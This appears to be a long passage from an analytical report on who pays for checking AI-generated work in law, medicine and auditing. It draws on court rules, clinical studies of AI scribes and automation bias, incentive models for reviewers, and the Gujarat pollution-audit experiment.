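Courts have responded with the kind of rule that Shavell recommended for people whom liability doesn't reach, one that applies before any harm occurs. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify in each filing that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. New York's court system adopted a model rule that judges have been able to apply since June. It requires anyone who files AI-assisted work to "carefully review" it, and their signature certifies that they did.

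A certificate can help a lawyer who didn't know the risk, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse later. It does much less for self-represented people. As Macintosh Zheng argues, someone who believes the cases exist will sign in good faith. Canada's Federal Court requires people to disclose their use of AI, but the judge must still check whether the citations are real. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it.

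Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects more broadly, finding no comparable evidence of how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are or how likely people are to notice them. Under the rules, lawyers are expected to know what each AI tool can and can't do, and the American Bar Association advised them in 2024 to match their checking to the tool and the task. The break-even rule leads to similar advice, but lawyers can't apply it without an error rate for each tool and task. Courts and bar associations have relied on training, checklists and signatures instead.

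Williams also argues that reviewing a draft can't reveal what it leaves out. A lawyer can honestly certify that every cited case is real and still file a brief that misses the case that decides the dispute. Finding a missing case requires repeating the research, as in the last row of the table above, and sanctions never give lawyers a reason to do that.

### Whether checking cancels what AI saves

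If lawyers did check everything, AI might not save them much. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that every gain in efficiency from AI creates "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He says the output needs this much checking because the systems have no means of determining whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached an answer. Lawyers also have strict duties of honesty and must stand by whatever they produce. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis and adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more.

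Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, replies that lawyers have always had to check drafts, including those by junior colleagues, and that editing a passable draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also faults Yuvaraj for offering no timings, saying little about contract work, drawing on older studies of AI errors and underrating how often people make mistakes. It claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite, so AI has exposed poor checking rather than caused it.

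A lawyer with more than thirty years' experience disputed that claim in the comments, saying he had never seen such practice. He added that AI creates a new burden, because someone can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist. Automatic citation checkers have since weakened this point, but not his other one, that the person checking also has to look for what the AI left out.

Neither side timed lawyers at work, but the checking ratio r (checking time divided by the time the work takes by hand) helps to show where each is right. Yuvaraj is right when r is close to one, as it is when the lawyer must repeat the research to be sure nothing is missing. When the lawyer only has to compare quotations with linked sources, r is small and most of the saving remains. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need light verification, from core legal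 work, which needs heavy verification.

The word "correspondingly" is the weak point of the hypothesis. Under Lijo's break-even rule, making errors ten times as expensive adds only a few minutes of checking to each draft, rather than multiplying the checking time by ten. A professional duty can require more checking than this, but reading every cited case doesn't take longer because the AI drafts faster. Reviews were also faster in the Los Angeles trial by Worledge and colleagues, which is evidence against the claim that checking usually cancels the gain from AI, although the students had a fixed list of requirements to check, which is easier than open-ended research.

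### Legal work that no opponent reads

Most legal work never reaches a judge. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a letter of advice, and the letter wrongly tells the client that it is too late to sue. The client drops a claim worth $50,000 and may never learn of the mistake. If 5% of such letters contain an error like this, the expected harm is $2,500 per letter, so an hour of checking at $300 is worthwhile. But if only one harmed client in twenty discovers the error and recovers the money from the lawyer, the lawyer's expected loss is $125 per letter, and a lawyer who cares only about money would skip the check.

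Clients can sue their lawyers for negligence, and liability insurance spreads the cost. Yuvaraj expects such lawsuits over AI-generated advice. He cites the consulting firm Deloitte as a forerunner, because it had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly produced. But a client can bring a claim only after finding the error, and no opposing party pays anyone to look for errors in an advice letter.

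Contracts fall between advice and court filings. The other side's lawyers read the draft, but they look for terms that hurt their client and have little reason to mention a gap that helps that client. A bad clause may also do no harm, because many contracts never lead to a dispute. Leaving some contract work unchecked is therefore an acceptable risk. Other unchecked work may cause trouble years later, when it is hard to tell who approved a clause or why.

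Some court filings have no active opponent either. In the Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, only court staff reviewed the claims before judgment, and the court had approved some claims with serious defects. AI didn't necessarily cause those defects, but they suggest what errors a court can miss when the other side is absent.

Consumers who ask a chatbot about a legal problem are the least protected. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal advice. A minority compared several AI models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before acting on it. Far more of the accounts didn't mention any checking. People may check without writing about it, and those who post on Reddit aren't typical of everyone with a legal problem, so the study can't show how often people check. The pattern does fit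 the incentives, since these users bear the loss from an error but lack the skill to check the advice and often can't afford to hire someone who can.

Lawyers will probably pay for a quick check of nearly all their court filings to confirm that the cited cases exist, because the check costs so little. In disputes over large sums, they and their opponents will also pay people to read the cases. Small claims will get less of this scrutiny, particularly where a solo lawyer faces someone without a lawyer. Judges and court staff will do most of the checking of filings by self-represented people, so the public will pay for it. A court could cut that cost by running every filing through a citation checker, which would catch invented cases but not bad arguments.

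Outside court, large companies can have their own lawyers review the advice and contracts they buy. Individuals and small businesses will mostly have to trust that their lawyer checked. Paid checking is unlikely for consumers who use a chatbot alone, but their alternative is often no help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Unchecked advice that is usually right could leave many of them better off, though those who get a wrong answer may miss a deadline or give up a valid claim without learning of the mistake.

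## Signing off versus inspecting: medical work

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is in a similar position to a lawyer who signs a certificate, except that no opposing side will search the note for mistakes. American licensing boards still hold the doctor responsible. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that the boards' federation, in its 2024 policy, makes physicians accountable for any harm from the AI they use but concedes that they may be unable to explain how the AI reached its answer.

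The signature proves only that a nominal check took place, not an effective one. The same review can be effective for a wrong drug name and useless for a missing symptom, so it helps to treat effectiveness as a probability. The chance that a review catches an error is

d = (chance that the reviewer inspects the work) × (chance that an inspection catches the error).

If doctors sign every note, inspect half of them and spot 60% of the errors in those, the records show 100% checking, but d, the share of errors caught, is 30%. Pay and penalties mostly affect whether doctors inspect at all, while skill, time and habit affect what they catch when they do. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) write in *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors, that the published evidence on AI note-taking doesn't address whether doctors inspect the notes or what their inspections catch.

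### Why attention gets more expensive as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school describe a *human-AI contracting paradox*, in which motivating someone to check an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. A simple version of the argument has four steps.

1. Checking a case costs a reviewer $5 of effort. The hospital can't see whether the reviewer checked, only whether the result was right.
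2. The hospital therefore pays a sum P for a right result and nothing for a wrong one.
3. A reviewer who checks always collects P. One who skips the check still collects it unless the AI was wrong, which happens with probability q.
4. Skipping therefore costs the reviewer q × P on average, and checking is worth the effort only if P is at least 5/q.

When the AI errs in 5% of cases, the hospital has to pay the reviewer $100 per case. When it errs in 0.5% of cases, the hospital has to pay $1,000 per case, although the check is no harder. At that lower error rate, the hospital is rewarding the reviewer for work the AI got right in 199 of every 200 cases.

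Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort catches more errors. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the average payment per case must be at least C/q, where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. For a given level of effort, this minimum is inversely proportional to q, as in the simple version.

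Cleverer pay schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove only that these schemes must pay a reviewer who is indifferent to risk at least C × log(1/q). Under this weaker bound, a tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to the minimum pay instead of multiplying it by ten. The minimum still grows without limit as the AI improves, and the proof doesn't show that any real scheme would cost that little.

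Both results assume that the hospital can withhold pay after an error but can't take money from the reviewer. If it could charge the reviewer $1,000 for each missed error, a fee of $5 per case would be enough even at an error rate of 0.5%, because skipping a check would then cost the reviewer $5 on average. Malpractice claims work a little like that charge, but only when somebody discovers the error and traces it to the review.

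Because of this paradox, a better AI system can leave the hospital worse off. Suppose an undetected error costs the hospital $10,000 and a check catches every error.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per case | Expected loss per case with no reviewer | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $500 | Pay a reviewer |
| 2% | $250 | $200 | Use the AI alone |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $50 | Use the AI alone |

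With the 2% system, the hospital stops reviewing and loses $200 per case, twice what it spends with the 5% system. A more accurate system is the better buy only if its error rate is below 1%. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, rational managers may respond by delaying adoption of advanced AI, relying on it alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

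But few doctors are paid per correct result. A doctor who is on a salary or charges by the visit earns the same for a careful review as for a quick signature. Better AI doesn't change the doctor's pay, but it weakens the reason to look. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says workers reduce their effort because they calculate that careful review is unlikely to find anything.

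### Paying for the inspection instead of the result

Random audits fail as a remedy if the auditor checks only whether the final result is right. A hospital that audits one case in ten has to pay ten times as much for each right answer it audits, so the average payment stays the same. The proof by Yin and colleagues covers such spot checks. But if the hospital audits the reviewer's conduct, and can see from its computer logs that a doctor signed a two-page note after four seconds, it no longer has to infer effort from results.

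Yin and colleagues propose that hospitals plant errors in a small share of the AI's drafts and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If a hospital plants errors in 5% of cases and pays $100 for each one caught, a reviewer who checks every case earns an average of $5 per case, which covers the effort regardless of how often the AI itself makes mistakes.

The planted errors must look like the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that people corrected in the past. In medicine, a planted error that the doctor misses must also not reach the patient's record. A clinic that plants errors in 500 notes a year needs software that restores the correct text every time. Planting errors in practice cases is safer, and Raka and colleagues recommend it for training, but a doctor who knows the case is an exercise may be more careful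 than usual.

A hospital could also pay reviewers only for the real errors they catch. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bounty would have to be $1,000, but the hospital would pay it in one case out of 200, so the average cost per case is again $5. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' proof, which covers only payments that depend on whether the final result was right, regardless of who made it right. But reviewers would wait months between payments, argue over what counts as an error, and lose income whenever the AI improved.

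All three schemes pay for effort, which doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on human review of AI output, cites research showing that people disproportionately miss rare errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when 5% of cases contain one, but only 40% when the AI improves and 1% of cases contain one. The share of cases with an undetected error then falls from 1% to 0.6%. Patients are better off, but cutting the AI's error rate to a fifth has reduced undetected errors by only 40%.

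### How often clinicians catch AI errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates reports that they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, which implies that they edited roughly another quarter but left the error in.

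Junior clinicians did worse in a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes. They caught 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 13% of the clinicians caught none.

Wrong advice can also spoil a diagnosis that a doctor would otherwise have got right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the sound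 recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points.

Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every participant had been trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether training affects *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Ashoo nonetheless takes the trial as evidence that training makes no difference.

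Warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of 72 physicians with AI training, in which three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, were again faulty. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

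Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

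Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Alex Moehring and colleagues gave hundreds of radiologists an AI tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, and they did no better on average than radiologists without it. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people under-responded to AI predictions and also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement in that study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Beyond that, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

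The exact detection rates in these experiments are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The share of faulty AI output ranged from 22% in the message study to 50% in the two diagnosis trials. Real errors are usually rarer, so doctors at work may miss more of them. But unlike participants in a simulation, they have a real patient to protect and often know the patient's history. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the effect of rarer errors.

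### Notes that doctors sign

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18% and invented statements in 11.5%, as Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't proposed, and another wrongly recorded diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious.

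These are only the errors the physicians noticed in notes on their own visits, so the true rate is probably higher. Other studies report very different figures, partly because the count depends so much on the review standard, as the comparison of AI scribes in the first section showed. A 2025 study of five scribes, cited by Federal Practitioner, found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm.

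Physicians left 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor had data completely unedited, but an unedited note may still have been checked. The physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader would have left many of them alone. Doctors in the message study also often edited a draft without removing its error. Edits are therefore a poor measure of d, although a sudden fall in editing may be a useful warning, which Taylor and colleagues propose watching for.

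Human review can work well on clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft, and omissions were especially hard to spot because the reader has to remember what is missing.

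A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 90 minutes for such reviews, or 4.5 minutes per patient's note. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time. Skipping the review of three notes would save about as much again. The hospital pays for the software, the doctor reviews the notes, usually without extra pay, and the patient bears most of the loss from a mistake.

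In Naito's formula, full review is possible only when V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' available time. A doctor who has 30 minutes to review notes that need 90 can inspect a third of them properly or all of them superficially. Naito argues that review becomes nominal where anyone can submit more material and volume keeps growing, as in patent offices. Diagnosis by a fixed medical staff may escape this, because the number of patients limits the volume. The number of patients also limits the volume of visit notes, so hospitals could in principle keep up by allowing time for review. They have little reason to do so if they can use the time AI saves for more appointments.

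Poor checking is also hard to detect, because the errors doctors miss don't get counted. If 1,000 notes contain 50 errors, the hospital counts 40 corrections when doctors catch 80% of them and ten when they catch 20%. A manager who sees corrections fall from 40 to ten might well conclude that the software has improved.

AI replies to patients currently get more scrutiny than the message study suggests, because many drafts aren't good enough to send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. In the real-world pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them, which requires at least reading them. This scrutiny will decrease as the drafts improve. In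 New York, the share of drafts used rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions.

### Screening mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored the mammograms in one group for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. In interim results, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026.

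Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* the same month. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that removing part of the second reading led to more missed cancers.

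The trial compared one whole arrangement with another, so its result already includes the effect of any tendency of radiologists to defer to the AI. A programme manager doesn't need to know how hard each radiologist looked if women with cancer get their diagnosis at least as early as before.

Few other kinds of medical work are as easy to measure as cancer screening, because a programme handles thousands of similar examinations and can count the cancers that appear before the next round. The programme also employs the readers, so it saves money when it can show that one reader is enough. But the evidence applies only to the system tested in the trial, so a programme that installs a new version has to keep counting the cancers that appear between rounds.

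### Testing a purchased tool

The Davis pilot evaluated a purchased product before wider use. It is closer to a system audit than to checking individual drafts, since a doctor who knows that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error still has to find out which ones. But it supplies the error rate, which is needed to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Unpaid physician volunteers at a teaching hospital each agreed to rate 20 drafts, for a total of 620. They rated only 356 (57%), despite regular reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

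Large hospitals have the strongest reason to run such tests, because reaching a given precision takes about the same effort whatever the hospital's size. With 19 serious errors in 356 drafts, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. A small practice that rated 50 drafts and found three serious errors could conclude only that the rate was between 2% and 16%. To match the precision at Davis, it would have to rate as many drafts and spread the cost over far fewer patients.

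Local tests will therefore probably happen mostly in big academic systems like Davis, which has 653 beds and its own AI oversight committee. Small hospitals could share the results, but Taylor and colleagues warn that severity ratings may vary between institutions and that a tool's performance can drift. Hospitals are also under pressure to buy tools before testing them. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that major health organisations were already using scribes or facing "enormous pressure" from clinicians to do so.

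### Health advice without a doctor

When consumers ask a chatbot about a symptom, no clinician signs off on the answer, even nominally. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test in which chatbots refused only two of 250 questions. The answers were consistently confident, but their references were poor, with a median completeness score of 40%. Newer models may well do better, but users can't tell which answers are poor.

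The company that runs the chatbot may have clinicians inspect a sample of answers to protect its reputation, but paying them to read every answer would probably cost far more than the answers earn. A patient who later sees a doctor may get the advice checked during the appointment, which leaves less time for other concerns. If the chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, however, they may never make an appointment.

 

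A warning from the chatbot would be cheaper. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu argues that a health AI should sometimes tell people clearly not to rely heavily on its answer. Such a warning could send the riskiest questions to someone who can check the answers, though it isn't a check itself. It helps only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

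### Whether high stakes keep checking intact

People often assume that medicine will stay well checked because mistakes can kill. The break-even rule partly supports this, since a larger loss justifies more checking, and most doctors care about their patients well beyond any risk to themselves.

In the best direct test, the September 2026 study, junior clinicians were no better at detecting false statements when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, so the result may not hold for senior doctors with real patients. But it is consistent with the two parts of d, because fear of harming someone may make a doctor look harder but doesn't give them the knowledge they lack or more time.

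The patient also has more at stake than the person who signs. Suppose an error in a note does harm equivalent to 6,000 minutes of work, and the doctor has a 1% chance of having to answer for it in full. The doctor's expected loss from the error is then 60 minutes. If it takes five minutes to find an error and ten to repair it, checking is worthwhile for a doctor who considers only that loss when more than 10% of notes contain such an error. When everyone's losses are counted, the threshold is below 0.1%. At Davis, 5.3% of drafts had serious errors. At that rate, checking would be worthwhile overall but not for the doctor alone, who would have only conscience as a reason to check and would have other patients waiting.

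High stakes reliably lead to rules that require a signature, because a signature costs an institution almost nothing. Checking is effective only if someone pays for the time it takes or measures the outcome.

| Medical work | Who pays for checking | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | The screening programme | Effective, while the programme keeps counting missed cancers |
| AI advice on a diagnosis | The hospital, through doctors' working time | Effective where doctors form their own view first or a test soon settles the question |
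| Replies to patients | The doctor or clinic, in unpaid time | Partly effective now, and less so as drafts improve |
| Visit notes | The doctor, in unpaid time | A signature on nearly all, with real inspection of some |
| Purchased tools | Large hospitals, for their own use | Local tests at big academic centres, and reliance on the vendor elsewhere |
| Chatbot advice to consumers | Nobody | No check and no signature |

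The forecast for visit notes is the easiest to change. A hospital that keeps recordings, with patients' consent, could pay someone to compare a random sample of signed notes with what people said in the room. That would measure the errors left after the doctor's review, which edit counts can't do. Checking 20 notes a week at 15 minutes each would take five hours. A large hospital could easily afford that, but a practice with two doctors probably could not.

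## Who hires and pays the checker: auditing and finance

A hospital that pays someone to compare signed notes with recordings also chooses that person, and can replace them the next year if the results are embarrassing. Companies have had the same problem since the nineteenth century, because they hire and pay the auditors who examine their accounts, and lenders and shareholders rely on the result. Auditing shows why people pay to have their own work checked and what happens when they also choose the checker.

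### Why companies bought audits before the law required them

Britain made company audits compulsory in 1844 and dropped the rule in 1856, but companies kept buying them. Among listed companies whose auditors are known, 77% used professionally qualified accountants in 1886. In the United States, certified accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, years before federal law required audits.

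Jensen and Meckling (1976) explain why managers would pay to be checked. An owner who has borrowed money might have to choose between a safe project, which makes the company worth $10 million, and a gamble, which makes it worth $9.4 million. The owner may prefer the gamble, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Lenders who expect this will offer worse terms, so the owner bears the $600,000 loss in advance. If the owner can spend $100,000 to convince lenders that the company will take the safe project, the owner ends up $500,000 better off.

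Jensen and Meckling call this spending *bonding costs*. One of their examples is a promise to have an outside auditor confirm the accounts. Lenders could do their own monitoring, but they would charge for it through the terms of the loan. The owner pays either way, and so wants the job done by whoever can do it most cheaply. Because a company already collects most of the data for its own use, it is usually cheapest for the company to prepare the accounts and for an outsider to test them.

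*Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) uses the history of auditing to support this view. Critics reply that companies also bought audits to head off stricter regulation or to get professional advice. Both motives probably mattered, and the voluntary purchase of audits doesn't show that companies bought enough of them.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that sells AI work. Suppose an AI-drafted credit report is worth $500 to a customer if it is right, and an error would cost the customer $1,000. A customer who thinks one report in five contains an error will pay at most $300. If a $100 check cuts the error rate to 2%, and the customer believes it, the price can rise to $480 and the seller gains $80 per report.

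But a customer who already believes that only 2% of reports are wrong will pay $480 for an unchecked one, so the seller gains nothing from the check. Jensen and Meckling assume that lenders and investors make unbiased guesses about what managers will do, which is reasonable for a bank with a credit department. Someone who trusts a fluent AI draft isn't making an unbiased guess. And the readers of the free website in the earlier example pay nothing, so there is no price to fall.

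### Inspecting only when the borrower can't pay

Even a suspicious lender doesn't want to inspect everything, because inspection costs money. Robert Townsend (1979) called this problem *costly state verification*. In his model, the borrower can see how a project turned out, but the lender has to pay to find out. His solution is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed amount and the lender inspects only if the borrower fails to pay it.

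For example, a lender puts $100,000 into a project that returns $150,000 nine times in ten and $40,000 otherwise. An inspection costs $10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the lender only needs to get its $100,000 back on average.

| When the lender inspects | Repayment if the project succeeds | Average cost of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No loan, since every borrower would report $40,000 | $0 |
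| Only when the borrower doesn't pay in full | $107,800 | $1,000 |
| Always | $117,800 | $10,000 |

In the middle row, a borrower who falsely reports failure faces an inspection, and the lender takes everything the project earned. So borrowers pay when they can, and the lender inspects one project in ten.

The rule is safe because a borrower who reports success has to prove it by handing over $107,800. Some AI work in finance comes with similar proof. If the cash balance an AI bookkeeper reports matches the bank's records, nobody needs to look further, so a person can investigate only the mismatches. An AI report that a property has kept its value comes with no such proof. A firm that inspects only the drafts its AI marks as doubtful is using Townsend's rule without the payment that makes it safe, and Ahuja found that an AI's stated confidence was often a weak guide to which answers were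 right.

### Whether lenders reward a voluntary audit

Most private companies in the United States don't have to buy an audit, so they are a good test of whether checking pays for itself. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a large database of these companies and found that those with audits paid significantly less to borrow. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when setting interest rates, which suggests that they were using the information and weren't simply rewarding companies for having an audit.

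Companies that choose an audit may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their interest rate. Cassar writes in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* that Minnis used a statistical model of that choice to correct for this. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why companies choose audits. Other researchers have reached different results, and some have found no link between audits and interest rates.

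*Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (2026) found the opposite of Minnis. Among 7,420 small private companies that didn't have to buy an audit between 2006 and 2022, those that bought one paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher. The gap held whether or not the auditor was one of the four largest firms. The paper's explanation is that companies often choose an audit because their ownership is complicated or because weak finances limit their access to loans. The gap probably arose because companies that lenders already trusted didn't need an audit, rather than because the audit itself made lenders more nervous.

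Both results can be true in different markets, so a voluntary check is an ambiguous signal. A software vendor may pay an outside firm to check its AI's financial reports because it is unusually careful or because its customers have complained.

The gain from an audit also depends on how much a company borrows. An annual audit that costs $20,000 and lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point saves more than it costs on loans above $4 million. A company that borrows $500,000 would save only $2,500 a year in interest, leaving it $17,500 worse off. Small businesses that use AI to prepare their accounts will therefore mostly go without an outside check unless a lender or the law requires one.

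### What makes a checker independent

A checker's *independence* is the degree to which the checker's pay and future business don't depend on passing the work. Almost every checker has some reason to please someone, so few are fully independent.

Linda DeAngelo separated independence from skill in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both find a problem and report it:

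quality = (chance of finding the problem) × (chance of reporting it once found).

An auditor's skill and effort determine how many problems they find, and their independence determines how many of those they report. An auditor who finds 80% of problems but reports a quarter of those is worth less to investors than one who finds 40% and reports them all.

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent because they have more to lose. Suppose each client brings an auditor $50,000 in future profit, and a client will leave if the auditor reports a problem. If the auditor hides the problem, there is a 10% chance that it becomes public and every client leaves. For an auditor with five clients, hiding the problem costs $25,000 on average, while reporting it costs $50,000. With 40 clients, hiding it costs $200,000 on average. On these figures, reporting the problem is the more profitable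 choice only for an auditor with more than ten clients.

The argument is weaker when one client brings in much more money than the others, or when problems rarely become public. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the auditor needs more than 100 clients. Size also did not stop Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

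### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution.

Auditors could lose their certification for a false report and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some were probably making up readings. Proper measurement at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, but plants that reported a payment had paid about $480 on average, and auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

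Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
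2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these *back-checks* could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

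The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers back-check a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors in advance or affecting their pay. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with an independent measurement.

Auditors under the old system cheated when reporting particulate matter, a form of air pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would look compliant without looking suspiciously good.

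| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The experiment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some cheating remained, since 39% is still far above 14%.

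Some audit firms worked under both systems. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants where they were assigned and paid through the experiment than at their other plants. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. It also didn't come simply from giving firms more money, since they would have had that money available for both kinds of plant.

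About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which mostly saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

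The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call both figures tentative.

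The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and go on inventing readings, and without random assignment, plants would still prefer lenient auditors even if back-checks were in place. Two years may also be too short to reveal the new system's weaknesses, because auditors could eventually learn to collude with the people who back-check them.

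### Accounts that investors rely on

When a company uses AI to prepare its published accounts, someone already pays to have the work checked. Investors and lenders have money at stake, the law requires listed companies to have an outside audit, and a named firm signs it. But the company still pays that firm. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2002 American law created a body to inspect and fine auditors, but that Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of such a rule.

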